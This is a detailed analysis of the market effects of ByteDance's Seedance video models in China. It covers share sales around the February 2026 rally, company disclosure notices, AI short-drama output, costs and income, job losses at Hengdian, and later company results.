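The subsidiary had been reducing its stake for years. In 2020 it bought 45.0 million shares from IReader's two founders, which were 11.23% of the company at the time. By January 2026 it held 26.3 million. IReader published the sale plan on 14 January. It allowed the subsidiary to sell up to 4,388,968 shares between 5 February and 6 May. The stated reason was the subsidiary's "own needs".

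The decision to sell was therefore public more than three weeks before testing of Seedance 2.0 began. The seller could still choose when to sell within the three-month window, and the plan said this would depend on market conditions and the share price. The seller sold nothing on 5 or 6 February, then used 98% of its allowance in the first four sessions after the release.

A ByteDance subsidiary could in principle have known the release date and waited until then to sell. But a shareholder with no advance knowledge would also have had good reason to sell that week, because the price was jumping and queues of buyers at the daily price limit made it easy to sell a large block without pushing the price down. The filings are consistent with either explanation, but the second requires fewer assumptions.

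The sale isn't strong evidence that ByteDance thought IReader was overpriced, either. The subsidiary kept 21.9 million shares, whose value rose by about 313 million yuan during the week, far more than it could have gained by selling the others at higher prices. The sale left it fewer than 100 shares below 5% of the company, so it may have sold specifically to get below that level. However, it said it intended to keep selling over the next 12 months and had no plan to buy.

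Investors learned of the sales too late to act on them before the holiday. IReader said in its notice of 11 February that its controlling shareholders, directors and managers had not traded the shares during the rise, but the ByteDance subsidiary was in none of those groups. IReader also described the subsidiary's plan to sell shares as unfinished, without disclosing that sales had begun on Monday. It received the subsidiary's report on 13 February and disclosed the sales that day, so it may not have known about them earlier.

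### Other sellers

Before the release, four senior people at COL Group had also announced plans to sell shares. In a notice dated 3 February, two directors, the finance chief and the chief operating officer proposed to sell up to 657,868 shares between 5 March and 4 June. They had received the shares as part of their pay and said they needed the money. None could sell under this plan during the rally.

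The planned sales were small, at 0.09% of the company, worth about 24 million yuan at the close on 13 February. Each person planned to sell a quarter of their holding, the most that company insiders may sell in a year. The plan followed COL's January surge, so the higher price may have encouraged it, but people who thought the shares were about to collapse might not have wanted to wait a month.

They carried out most of the planned sales. Zhongwen Online's *Announcement on the Completion of Share Reduction Plan* (2026), a filing under COL's Chinese name, puts the total at 649,682 shares. The chief operating officer, Yang Ruizhi, seems not to have sold any, because COL's notice of Yang's resignation in May lists the same holding as in February, 31,800 shares. The other three sold all but 236 of the shares they had planned to.

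A court forced the sale of shares in the drama producer Huanrui Century after a shareholder defaulted on a debt secured by them. 欢瑞世纪's *关于公司持股5%以上股东所持部分股份被司法强制执行暨解除质押及冻结的进展公告* (2026) reports that 7 million of those shares, 0.71% of the company, changed hands on 10 and 11 February in block trades, which buyers and sellers negotiate outside the ordinary order book. The company gave no price.

Huanrui's shares rose by the limit on the first of those days, but the sale was probably not an insider's attempt to take advantage of the Seedance craze. The company had announced it on 16 January, and the required wait of 15 trading days ended on 6 February. The forced sale may also have contributed to the fall in Huanrui's shares on 12 February, since almost 16 million more of the shareholder's shares were awaiting sale. It explains at most part of the fall, because investors had known about those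 shares since January too.

### What the standard wording leaves out

Most of the other notices give no useful information about AI video. Shares in Rongxin Culture, a book publisher on ChiNext, beat the market by more than 30 percentage points over 9 and 10 February, which implies a gain of roughly 35% to 44%. In its notice, the company said that business was normal, that it had no undisclosed news and that its controlling shareholders had not traded. It did not mention AI or short dramas, or suggest why investors might want its shares.

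Rongxin had used almost identical text in a notice about a price rise in October 2025. The February notice was accurate, but its statement about the controlling shareholders did not show whether the founders thought the price was too high. The founders and their partnership held 30.5 million shares, or 36% of the company, that they could not sell on the exchange until 9 March, according to a notice about the end of the restriction. In April they announced plans to sell up to 2.49 million.

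Bona Film used similar language after its shares trailed the market by more than 20 points on 24 and 25 February. The company reported that business was normal and that its operating environment had not changed significantly. Nationwide holiday ticket sales had just fallen 40%. The directors may have meant that no single event had changed the company, but the filing left out the cause of the fall in its shares, which investors could have found in the cinema news.

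Huanrui's notice of 24 February was also about a fall in its share price. The company repeated its forecast of a 200 million yuan loss for 2025 and described the court-ordered sale. It expected a loss of 400 million yuan before one-off items, 82% more than in 2024. The notice did not mention AI either.

| Company | Share price movement disclosed | Information about AI drama | Forecast 2025 result (million yuan) |
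|---|---|---|---|
| IReader | +52.31% over ten sessions to 13 February | At most 1% of 2025 main-business revenue | Loss of about 195 |
| Decai | +46.40% over four sessions to 12 February | New subsidiary with no orders or revenue | Profit of 51–61 |
| Rongxin | More than 30 points above the market, 9–10 February | None | Loss of 15–21 |
| Huanrui | More than 20 points below the market, 12–24 February | None | Loss of about 200 |
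| Bona | More than 20 points below the market, 24–25 February | None | Not in the notice |

Part of the difference seems to come from the exchanges' templates. Notices from IReader and Decai, which are listed in Shanghai, include a section on media reports, market rumours and fashionable themes. Notices from Rongxin, Huanrui and Bona, which are listed in Shenzhen, have no such section, so their silence about AI doesn't show that they had no AI business or that they were hiding one. Shenzhen companies can still volunteer the information, as COL did in January when it denied involvement in generative engine optimization.

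The Shanghai section can also contain a standard denial that is hard to take literally. In its February warnings, Decai explained its connection to the comic-drama theme. In its notice about the later fall, it said it was not involved in any fashionable theme, yet it reported no change in its business. Specific figures, such as a revenue share or a capital contribution, are much better evidence than general denials because they are easier to check, although directors are legally responsible for both.

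The rules also don't require a notice from companies whose gains were large but below the threshold. COL's jump on Monday was well short of it, and its shares ended the week only slightly higher, so COL never had to publish a notice unless its shares rose much further in between. Investors therefore got a figure for AI revenue from IReader, which fewer English-language reports mentioned, but not necessarily from COL, the main example in many of those reports.

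## What happened to video production afterwards

Much of what the brokers predicted about production came true in 2026. Chinese producers released many times more short dramas than in 2025, most of them made with AI, and an AI drama cost much less than a filmed one. Spending on AI dramas also looks likely to beat the February forecast. But cheaper video did not lead to higher profits for most producers. Revenue grew far more slowly than the number of dramas, and very few titles found a large enough audience to cover their costs.

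### The number of dramas

The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted about 128,000 short dramas released in the first quarter, including about 122,000 AI dramas. Caixin's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026) reports that the association counted 239,000 in the second quarter, including 153,000 AI dramas. By these counts, AI's share fell from 95% to 64%. But in November Cao Shumin, who heads the national broadcasting regulator, said that nearly 550,000 short dramas were released from January to October, about 17 times the total for 2025, and that more than 94% of them were AI dramas.

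These figures conflict. Xu (2026) calculated in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* that even if every drama released after June had been an AI drama, the share by October would be at most 83% based on the association's counts. Xu found no definition of an AI drama from either body and suspected that they classify animated comic dramas differently.

China News Service (2026) gave another explanation in *微短剧二季度成绩单*, its summary of the association's second-quarter guide. It reported that filmed dramas had recovered from about a tenth of releases to nearly four-tenths. That would mean about 86,000 filmed dramas in three months, but producers released only about 33,000 short dramas of any kind in all of 2025. According to Yicai's *AI冲击下的横店* (2026), DataEye counted 5,161 new filmed dramas on Douyin in February, just over 2,800 in May and between 1,000 and 2,000 in June. Douyin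 is only one platform, though a very large one. Most of the 86,000 were probably not filmed dramas, which fits Xu's explanation better.

The overall growth is easier to confirm. DataEye counted 221,900 new AI and comic dramas on Douyin alone in the first half of the year, while the association counted 275,000 AI dramas nationwide. The table combines the association's counts for the first half with the regulator's running totals for later months.

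| Period in 2026 | Short dramas released | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 128,000 | 43,000 |
| April–June | 239,000 | 80,000 |
| July–August | about 63,000 | 32,000 |
| September–October | about 120,000 | 60,000 |

The summer dip may come partly from combining two counts that don't match.

Seedance 2.0 doesn't explain all of this growth, which began before its release. An analysis of the 5,000 most popular short dramas on Douyin each month found 4 fully AI-generated titles in January 2025, 69 in October and 217 in November, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *AI要给微短剧“洗牌”？* (2026). The first quarter of 2026 also included five weeks before the model's release. Still, a column that Xu cited said about 95% of short-drama producers used Seedance.

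### What a drama costs

A producer in Hunan, speaking to People's Daily Overseas Edition under the pseudonym Wen Huan, said a mid-priced drama of 60 two-minute episodes used to cost 500,000 to 600,000 yuan to film. With AI, each episode costs 2,000 to 3,000 yuan, or 120,000 to 180,000 yuan for the whole drama, a saving of 64% to 80%. Wen had just moved into AI drama and had a reason to describe it favourably, but the comparison is one of the most useful available because it covers dramas of the same length and class.

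Xinhua's *AI短剧火到海外，千亿赛道凭“新”突围* (2026) gives similar industry cost estimates of 500,000 to 1 million yuan for a filmed drama and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for an AI drama of the same standard. Xinhua did not say who made the estimates or how long the dramas were.

Wen's figures don't support reports of a much larger fall, from 30,000 yuan a minute to between 3,000 and 5,000. At 30,000 yuan a minute, Wen's 120-minute drama would have cost 3.6 million yuan to film, at least six times the actual cost. The reported new price of 3,000 to 5,000 yuan a minute is roughly what Wen used to pay for live action. The reported fall doesn't describe ordinary short drama, though it might describe expensive animation or special effects.

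Another comparison is between a good AI drama with realistic actors, at under 200,000 yuan, and a leading filmed drama, at 1.5 to 3 million. Both prices are believable. A company interviewed for Xinmin Weekly's *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026) was spending 1 to 1.5 million yuan on each of its filmed dramas and casting only top actors. But much of that money pays for famous actors. The magazine reported that one star earned 70,000 yuan a day in 2025. The implied saving of 87% or more therefore comes partly from not hiring stars, which would also reduce the cost of a filmed drama.

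AI video production kept getting cheaper during the year. In February, Guosen's analysts had put the cost at 800 to 1,000 yuan a minute. By August a subcontractor in Zhengzhou was making comic dramas for about 500 yuan a minute, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026). The original client paid more than that, because several other contractors took a share first. In November an analyst at the broker 财信 put the lowest cost of some comic dramas at 350 yuan a minute, according to Eastmoney's *火山引擎新模型发布！AI影视降本提速* (2026).

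None of these figures appears to include promotion, which Huaxi Securities estimated at perhaps 70% of the total cost of an AI drama. On that estimate, a drama that costs 150,000 yuan to produce costs another 350,000 to promote. If a filmed version costs 550,000 yuan to produce and the same 350,000 to promote, switching to AI cuts production costs by 73% but total costs by only 44%.

### How much footage producers keep

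The 90% usable rate that brokers quoted in February is still unproven. TMTPost's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* (2026), a commentary from November, repeats the claim that the rate rose from 20% to 90% but gives no source. Producers' accounts vary widely. One producer in Xi'an said that a clip of about ten seconds took one or two attempts and never more than three, according to Wallstreetcn's *Research* (2026). An average of one to two attempts implies a usable rate of 50% to 100%.

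The makers of *Hell Grind*, a feature-length AI film, generated more than 16,000 clips for its first 22 minutes and used 253 shots, TMTPost reported. That is about 63 clips per shot. If the clips averaged five seconds and cost 1 yuan a second, generating them would have cost about 80,000 yuan, or 3,600 yuan per finished minute. Phone viewers forgive faults that a cinema audience would notice, and quick cuts hide many of them. The share of clips that are usable therefore depends heavily on what the producer is making, so a single figure for the model is not very meaningful.

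The price of a clip also excludes some of the producers' work. Wu Yuming, a scriptwriter, told Xinmin Weekly that a 50,000-character script for live action might need 80,000 characters for AI. The extra text describes details a film crew would already know, such as what the room and the heroine look like. Producers then have to join the clips, at least 240 of them for a one-hour drama at 15 seconds per clip. A character's face may change between clips or when the character turns to the side.

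Some producers now film emotional close-ups with actors and generate crowds and landscapes with AI, which saves nearly 60% of the cost of effects and locations, according to TMTPost's *中国短剧行业走向精品化，一季度AI短剧占比达95%* (2026).

### Seedance 2.5 and its cheaper version

A week after Seedance 2.0 came out, users were queuing for more than ten hours a day, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026). ByteDance released version 2.5 in the summer, less than six months later. It generates up to 30 seconds of video at a time and accepts 50 reference files, up from 12. Users can also change one object in a clip without regenerating the rest, specify the second when something should happen, and use a plain grey 3D model to fix the positions of the actors and camera.

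These changes deal with several of the problems producers had complained about. A 30-second limit halves the minimum number of clips in a one-hour drama to 120, and editing one object should waste less footage. But Seedance 2.5 cost about 1.50 yuan a second, judging from the later discount, compared with about 0.95 for version 2.0 in March.

Some producers went back from Seedance 2.5 to 2.0. Cao Yun, who works for an animation company in Hangzhou, told TMTPost that version 2.0 fills in the gaps in a vague description, while 2.5 follows instructions more literally. Version 2.5 therefore suits people who can specify a camera position and lighting, but many of Cao's colleagues had no training as directors. They also risked a worse performance rating if they used too much computing power on failed clips, so they had little reason to experiment. After six months, the company had finished about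 20 minutes of an animated film for cinemas.

The Zhengzhou subcontractor used Seedance 2.5 mainly for the sample that wins a contract, such as a character's first close-up or a big landscape, and made most of the drama with 2.0 or something cheaper. Clients had seen better work elsewhere and now expected quality that used to cost at least 1,000 yuan a minute, but they paid about 500. An employee said the company could hardly win orders without the better models, but using them made it hard to turn a profit.

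On 12 November Volcano Engine released Seedance 2.5 flash. Eastmoney reported that it costs about 0.99 yuan per second of 720p video, 34% less than the full version, and generates the video twice as fast. Flash still produces 30-second clips but accepts only 20 reference files.

The discount brought the price back to roughly what Seedance 2.0 had cost in March, but for a better model. A generated second cost about three times the 0.33 yuan in the February example, although producers who could accept lower quality had cheaper models to choose from.

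### Viewing and revenue

In the first quarter, AI dramas accounted for 95% of releases but only 4% of "core plays", according to an article that Xu cited. Xu could not find a definition of core plays and treated the figure as a rough indication. DataEye's figures for the Lunar New Year period show a similar pattern. There were about 50 AI dramas for every filmed one, but filmed dramas received 25 times as many plays in total, or about 1,250 times as many per title. The holiday fell soon after Seedance 2.0 came out, so few of those AI dramas could have benefited from it.

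Some later AI dramas were very popular. 《被裁掉的女孩》 ("The Girl Who Was Laid Off") passed 300 million plays on Douyin, and three people made most of its early episodes with a fairly basic tool. For the second season, the team switched to Seedance 2.5 and had to release episodes faster, and viewers liked it less. Another hit, *The Inverse Zone*, came from a team of three that could not afford live action (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*). Its story is original, so the team did not need to license a novel. These cases support Huatai's February argument about scarce writing and directing talent more than the argument for large libraries of web fiction.

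Of the 221,900 AI and comic dramas that appeared on Douyin in the first half of the year, only 1,055 (0.48%) passed 100 million plays. Fewer than 1.3% reached 50 million, the break-even point in DataEye's figures.

A drama that costs 100,000 yuan to produce may no longer recover that cost even with 50 million plays. Eastmoney reported Huaxi's estimate that income per 10,000 plays had fallen from 30–100 yuan to 5–10 yuan. The table applies those rates to a drama with that budget.

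| Income per 10,000 plays | Income from 50 million plays | Plays needed to recover 100,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yuan | 500,000 yuan | 10 million |
| 30 yuan | 150,000 yuan | 33 million |
| 10 yuan | 50,000 yuan | 100 million |
| 5 yuan | 25,000 yuan | 200 million |

At the new rates, a 100,000-yuan drama needs at least 100 million plays to recover its production cost, before promotion costs. Only about one title in 200 got that many. A 100-minute drama made at the lowest reported cost, 350 yuan a minute, would still need 35 to 70 million plays. Income from foreign viewers or sponsors would lower these thresholds, and the best titles may get better terms. But income per play fell by at least two-thirds, while the production prices quoted during the year roughly halved, so producers lost more to competition and platform pricing than they saved on production.

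Feng Ji warned in February that content faced unprecedented inflation, and by August a broker was describing the supply of AI comic dramas as saturated and their hit rate as falling, according to 中财网's *Seedance 2.5发布驱动AI视频内容时代* (2026). The researcher Sun Jiashan told People's Daily Overseas Edition that some AI dramas earned their makers only tens of yuan.

The market as a whole did better than the brokers expected. Guosen had cited a forecast of 24 billion yuan for comic dramas in 2026. By November DataEye expected AI and comic dramas together to bring in about 40 billion, and Huaxi put the growth at 138%, which implies a 2025 base of 16.8 billion. The February forecast used the same base, so the two forecasts seem comparable. DataEye also expected more than 600 million users, or less than 67 yuan of revenue per user, down from about 140 in 2025.

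Some of this money would otherwise have gone to filmed dramas. The regulator said the short-drama market passed 100 billion yuan in 2025, and Xinhua reported a forecast of more than 121 billion for 2026, including AI and comic dramas. If the 2025 total also included comic dramas, AI and comic dramas would account for all or nearly all of the growth.

Exports are another source of income. A company in Changsha told Xinhua that it had used AI to remake a popular Chinese drama in English, Spanish and Portuguese and had earned almost 1 million yuan in two months. Filming three versions would have taken three teams. The company's earnings may not be typical, but by the end of September more than 60% of the short dramas that Chinese companies released abroad were AI dramas.

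### Failed reviews and disputes over rights

Producers earn nothing from dramas that platforms refuse to show. Qin Zijian, whose company moved into AI drama in early March, told Xinmin Weekly that nearly 70% of its AI output in March and April failed review. Some fantasy and mystery titles were too violent or touched on sensitive subjects. In others, a realistic character gradually came to look like a celebrity, and the platform's automatic check rejected the drama for infringing that person's likeness rights.

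Qin said that other companies had the same problem, but there is no industry-wide failure rate to confirm this. Failure rates may also be unusually high in a company's first two months with new tools. If 70% of finished dramas did fail and none could be repaired, each approved drama would cost 3.3 times as much to produce, which would cancel most or all of Wen's saving. In practice, a producer can often replace the offending clips.

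By mid-September platforms had also removed 68,000 short dramas for breaking the rules, equivalent to 16% of releases up to August, according to *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成* (陈, 2026). An official said that AI dramas accounted for more than nine-tenths of the material involved. They also made up more than nine-tenths of releases on the regulator's count, so this doesn't show that AI dramas were more likely to break the rules than filmed ones.

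New rules require a visible AI label on every episode from 1 September. In November the regulator told platforms to have a person review every title before release, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas*. The cost of this review is modest. At 1,800 titles a day and 100 minutes each, watching everything once takes 3,000 hours, or about 375 people working eight-hour days. Several platforms reviewing the same titles would need more. Delays and stricter judgements could affect producers more than the reviewers' wages do.

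Hollywood objected to Seedance 2.0 almost immediately. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters after users shared clips of characters such as Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). ByteDance promised safeguards against copying famous characters and celebrities. The letters were a bigger threat to ByteDance than to Chinese drama makers, who mostly used original characters or Chinese novels. Stricter enforcement should help IP owners, because it gives producers a reason to pay for popular characters.

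Chinese actors have similar complaints about the use of their faces and voices. In November the regulator began a two-month campaign against stolen likenesses and repetitive content. The rules should favour companies that can prove they have permission, including listed ones with legal departments, over one-person studios.

### Actors and crews at Hengdian

Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang with China's largest complex of film sets, was the centre of the filmed short-drama boom. It hosted 4,016 new productions in 2025, more than triple the 2024 number. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the number of short-drama crews working there each week fell from nearly 60 to about 20, according to Caixin Weekly's *横店人聚散* (2026). A local director independently estimated the fall at 60% to 70%.

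Other figures are harder to reconcile. Zhejiang Daily's *读懂横店的转身* (2026) reports that short-drama starts fell by three-quarters in the first quarter, but that the average number of crews filming each week fell by only 24.84% in the first half. The second figure may include films and television series. Yicai counted 1,499 short-drama crews by the end of May and called this a fall of at least half. For that to be right, three-quarters of the 2025 productions would have had to arrive in the first five months of that year, which seems unlikely. Caixin's weekly comparison is probably the best guide.

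The people who worked on these dramas lost income quickly. Wang Yulu, an actress who usually plays maids, went from two or three roles a month to one every two months, and her pay for a part with three lines fell from 400 yuan to 150–200. A director's daily rate dropped from 5,000–6,000 yuan to 2,000–3,000. By July, pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% for mid-ranking actors, according to state television figures in Chen Xi's *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (2026).

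Many of these jobs were already precarious before AI. Peking University's *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (2026) estimated that short dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025 for 36.85 million working days, an average of about 53 days each. Pay had also risen very fast during the boom, so comparisons with 2025 use an unusually high baseline.

AI was only one cause of the decline. Caixin's *“影视寒冬”来袭 横店片场免租金、AI化* (2026) also blamed lower investment and the loss of viewers. In March, ByteDance's Hongguo app suspended many filmed projects and stopped guaranteeing producers a minimum payment, according to reports that Xinmin Weekly cited. A Douyin vice-president replied that the company was adjusting the guarantees and would keep investing in filmed drama. Hongguo's decision may have been a response to cheap AI dramas, so the effects of AI and lower investment are difficult to separate.

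Mid-budget productions suffered most. Wen said low-budget producers who did everything themselves and high-budget ones with famous actors could still survive. One company told Zhejiang Daily that it was still making ten filmed dramas a month and planned to expand. Some actors now drive taxis or play characters for tourists. Visitors to Hengdian can pay 388 yuan to star in a short drama of their own.

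As many as 80% of Hengdian's sound stages stood empty at the worst point. In October the studio complex stopped charging rent for more than 130 of them and partnered with Volcano Engine. Film crews can now use part of what they spend on shooting to pay for AI computing. The partners also plan to turn Hengdian's sets, costumes and extras into 300,000 reusable digital assets within five years.

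## What happened to the companies' profits and shares afterwards

IReader and COL Group still lost money in the first nine months of 2026, but far less than in the same months of 2025. COL reduced its loss mainly by spending less on promotion, and its revenue then fell sharply. The building contractor Decai, which had no AI drama revenue in February, had earned some by June, helped by credit from ByteDance.

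| Million yuan | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| COL revenue (change on a year earlier) | 310 (+33%) | 268 (−17%) | 255 (−44%) |
| COL net result | −46 | +3 | −89 |
| IReader revenue (change on a year earlier) | 794 (+24%) | 989 (+12%) | 992 (+6%) |
| IReader net result | −34 | −16 | −18 |

### COL Group

COL's loss narrowed from 87.9 million yuan to 45.8 million in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by 77 million yuan, which COL credited to business abroad in its *2026 年第一季度报告* (中文在线, 2026), filed under its Chinese name, but selling expenses rose by 62 million. About 37 million of the 42 million improvement came from companies that COL only partly owns, whose results went from costing it 17.0 million yuan to earning it 20.5 million. One of them is Crazy Maple Studio, which runs the overseas short-drama app ReelShort. 朱, 柴 and 赵 (2026) reported in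 *传媒行业26Q3业绩总结*, a review for the broker Sinolink, that it became profitable in the first half.

In the first half, revenue from short dramas and products based on COL's stories doubled to 411 million yuan, 71% of the total, while revenue from web fiction fell 55% to 145 million. Much of the short-drama revenue came from FlareFlow, COL's own app for viewers abroad. According to 网易's *中文在线Q3* (2026), FlareFlow lost more than 470 million yuan in 2025 and then made a profit of about 152 million in six months, on revenue of 253 million.

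That profit is hard to interpret. COL as a whole lost about 43 million yuan in the half-year, so the rest of the group must have lost around 195 million. In its article on the half-year results, Yicai reported only that FlareFlow had reached monthly break-even, which seems inconsistent with keeping 60% of its revenue as profit. The way COL divides costs between FlareFlow and its other subsidiaries may explain the difference.

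COL then cut its promotion abroad. Its selling expenses fell by 276 million yuan over nine months, equal to about 70% of the reduction in its loss. Third-quarter revenue fell 44%, and DoNews' *中文在线2026年三季度营收降43.95%，终止H股上市* (2026) put the quarter's loss at 89.06 million yuan. The third-quarter report gave no figures for FlareFlow. 网易 estimated FlareFlow's revenue at 76 to 108 million yuan, down from a quarterly average of 126 million in the first half, assuming that COL's other revenue changed by no more than 10%. If that is roughly right, many of FlareFlow's viewers came because of advertising, and cheaper production does little to reduce advertising costs.

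None of these figures covers AI dramas alone. AI titles made up just over 10% of the nearly 7,000 dramas on FlareFlow, so the doubling of short-drama revenue can't be taken as growth in AI dramas. In COL's annual report for 2025, the chairman put the extra revenue from AI comic dramas at "tens of millions" of yuan over nine months, at most about 6% of the year's total. The first-quarter report described output four times as high as a year earlier and capacity for more than 1,000 AI dramas a year, but didn't include what the dramas earned.

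COL did say that making a drama with AI cost 80% to 90% less than filming one, and it now tests scripts with AI before deciding whether to hire actors. Yicai argued that stories were becoming valuable again because ByteDance's Hongguo app had moved some projects that used its free scripts from guaranteed payments to a share of revenue. That argument supports the February case for IP owners, although the article reads like promotion for COL and calls it the undoubted leader in dramas that combine actors with AI. Nine months of results don't yet show a profit from that advantage.

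COL also needs money. At the end of September it had 192 million yuan in cash and 393 million in debt due within a year. Its operations had brought in 127 million yuan in the first half but used about 84 million in the third quarter. In October the board dropped a plan to list in Hong Kong. A high share price helps a company in this position even if the new business earns nothing, because the company can raise the same amount by issuing fewer shares.

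### IReader

IReader's revenue held up better. In its first-quarter filing, 掌阅科技's *2026 年第一季度报告* (2026), the company announced that it had turned its strategy fully to AI short dramas. Its first-half revenue from short dramas and other businesses derived from its fiction rose 41% to 1.185 billion yuan, according to 新浪证券's *AI短剧业务“热火朝天” 掌阅科技Q3营收环比增长却几乎停滞* (2026). Revenue from everything else IReader sells, mostly digital reading, therefore fell by about 13%.

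Revenue then almost stopped growing, rising only 0.2% from the second quarter to the third. 新浪证券 suggested that the short-drama boom might be over for IReader, or that viewers had become more expensive to attract and hits rarer. One flat quarter is weak evidence for any of these explanations, but investors would expect faster growth from a company whose costs had fallen sharply in a market growing by more than 100% a year.

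IReader's nine-month loss shrank by about 145 million yuan to 68.4 million. 掌阅科技's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) attributed the third-quarter improvement to better-targeted marketing and changes in research staff. Research spending fell by about 46 million yuan over the nine months, nearly a third of the total improvement. 新腕儿's *掌阅科技Q3* (2026) reported that selling expenses still rose, from 1.676 to 1.782 billion yuan. These expenses were 64% of revenue, so IReader would still spend heavily on finding viewers even if production cost nothing.

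The cash figures also make the business look slightly better than it is. IReader's operations brought in 52.7 million yuan over nine months, but its unpaid bills to suppliers grew by 152 million. The company still had enough money to wait for results, with almost 1.5 billion yuan in cash and no bank loans.

IReader reported that its AI platform had released more than 1,000 comic dramas but did not disclose what they earned. One of its AI dramas with realistic actors, 《彪悍人生》, passed 580 million plays on Douyin. Those plays would bring in 290,000 to 580,000 yuan at Huaxi's estimate of 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 plays, or 1.7 to 5.8 million yuan at the older rates of 30 to 100 yuan. A hit of this size may get better terms and can earn money elsewhere, but IReader would need a great many such hits to affect quarterly revenue of 992 million yuan, let alone to earn the hundreds of millions in extra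 annual profit that its February share price implied.

On 27 November the news site Caiwen asked IReader's chairman, Cheng Xiangjun, how often the company's dramas became hits and whether the hits paid for the failures. Cheng replied that uneven returns are common to all creative businesses. That is true, but an investor would need to know the average return to value the business.

ByteDance's subsidiary sold IReader shares during the February rally and said it intended to sell more, but at the end of September it still held all of its remaining 21.9 million shares.

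### Decai's subsidiary and its credit from ByteDance

Fujian Qixiang Wuxian, the comic-drama company that Decai set up with a partner in December 2025, had revenue of 67,000 yuan in the first quarter. For the first half, it lost 5.62 million yuan on revenue of 24.57 million, according to 东方财富网's *4天3板德才股份：漫剧孙公司奇想无限仍处于亏损状态* (2026). It earned 19.27 million yuan of that revenue, or 78%, in June alone, according to 和讯网's *4天3板，建筑装饰公司靠AI漫剧月入近2000万* (2026). A steady business would not usually earn so much of its revenue in one month, but a fast-growing new one might.

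Qixiang sells AI tools to people who make dramas, through subscriptions and usage charges, so it doesn't mainly depend on hits. It buys computing from ByteDance's Volcano Engine. In May Decai guaranteed up to 20 million yuan of credit that Volcano Engine extended to Qixiang, and on 28 July Decai raised the limit to 50 million. Qixiang has 30 days to pay for what it uses, according to Decai's filing of 29 July.

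Before the increase, Decai was guaranteeing a balance of just under 10 million yuan. If that was a month's bill, Qixiang owed ByteDance the equivalent of about half its June revenue. Decai owns only 51% of Qixiang but must pay the whole debt if Qixiang can't, and its partner has given it no security in return. The new limit was nearly seven times Qixiang's net assets at the end of March and more than Decai's first-half profit of 44.2 million yuan.

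Investors who bought Decai in February because of an empty subsidiary were therefore right that it would do some business in AI drama, but that business was still small, at about 2% of Decai's half-year revenue. The larger AI figures the company and analysts quote include other activities. Decai signed 974 million yuan of "new business" contracts in the first half, but 德才股份's *关于 2026 年第二季度主要经营数据情况的公告* (2026) defines this as trade in servers, graphics cards and storage, and software services. 中财网's *德才股份Q3主业回暖 AI新签11亿加速变现* (2026) gives AI-related revenue of 147 million yuan for the half-year, of which Qixiang contributed about a sixth.

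Decai's adjusted profit for the third quarter was 1.2 million yuan. The company would have made a loss without a 47.8 million yuan gain, unrelated to video, from reversing earlier provisions for bad debts.

### Later share prices

People who bought in February did well or badly depending on which share they bought and on which day. The table compares two shares that rose by the daily limit that month with the CSI 300 and the media sector. Decai's February value is an estimate based on its ratio of price to net assets and the net assets implied by the July filing, so the later changes shown for Decai could be wrong by a few percentage points.

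| | Change from 6 February to mid-February | Change from 6 February to later dates |
|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | +0.4% (13 February) | about +1.4% (27 February) |
| Media sector | +3.5% (13 February) | −1% to −2% (27 February); −8% to −9% (6 March) |
| Decai | +46% (12 February) | about −28% (28 September); +6% (14 October); −1% (15 October) |
| Shanghai Film | +21% (10 February) | more than +21% (11 November); at least +9% (12 November) |

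Decai closed at 32.88 yuan on 28 September and at 48.90 on 14 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *7天4次触及涨停，装修公司站上AI漫剧风口* (2026). Anyone who bought on 12 February, after four limit-ups, was still down about 27% at the October close. Someone who had owned the shares since 6 February was slightly ahead for a day or so, eight months later. Decai had begun to earn revenue from AI during that time.

Shanghai Film did better. Its dividend-adjusted closing price reached a record on 11 November, so anyone who had bought in February and still held the shares was ahead that day. The next day, the price fell by the daily limit. AI video brought in less than 0.5% of the company's revenue up to the end of October, according to Eastmoney, so profits from AI can't have supported the record. IReader or COL could have done better or worse than either share.

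### Reactions to later versions of Seedance

By late September Decai's shares were well below their price before Seedance 2.0, so any gain from Seedance 2.5 in the summer hadn't lasted. The next big rally in the theme began around 30 September, and 和讯网 attributed it to other news. ByteDance's overseas short-drama app, PineDrama, had passed 100 million downloads in about nine months, the film studio Bona had set a cinema release date for a feature film made with AI, and several cities were offering subsidies. Shenzhen would pay 30% of a project's cost, up to 2 million yuan.

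The shares that rose were largely the same as in February. On 12 October IReader, Decai, Huanrui and Bona all reached their 10% limit, and COL and the book publisher Rongxin also gained. Investors seem to have bought the same group of AI drama shares whenever the theme was in the news, whether or not the news concerned a video model.

Volcano Engine released the cheaper Seedance 2.5 flash on Thursday 12 November. A lower price is more certain to help producers than February's rumoured usable rate was, because it applies to every clip. But film and cinema shares made far fewer large gains that day than on 10 February, when nine rose by the daily limit. Shanghai Film fell by the limit, and Wentou Holdings, another film company, touched its upper limit in the morning and then dropped back. The week's strongest gains came before the release. Over the five sessions to 12 November, 36 film-related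 shares rose and 27 fell, with Shanghai Film up 30% and Wentou up 23%.

Investors may have reacted a day late, since a market blogger described film shares as surging while the wider market fell on Friday 13 November. Or the price cut may have been a smaller surprise, because ByteDance had already been lowering its prices. Zhewen Pictures rose 17% in the week to 12 November although it told investors it had no AI short-drama business, so weekly gains in this group are a poor guide to which companies benefit from cheaper clips.

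### Kuaishou and the long-video platforms

Kuaishou reportedly plans to list its video model, Kling, separately. Investors could then buy a share whose value depended mainly on a video model, which nobody could do when Seedance 2.0 came out. They would also have to judge how much Kling can charge while ByteDance keeps cutting its prices. That question is less pressing for Kuaishou's shareholders now because the company also earns money from advertising on short dramas.

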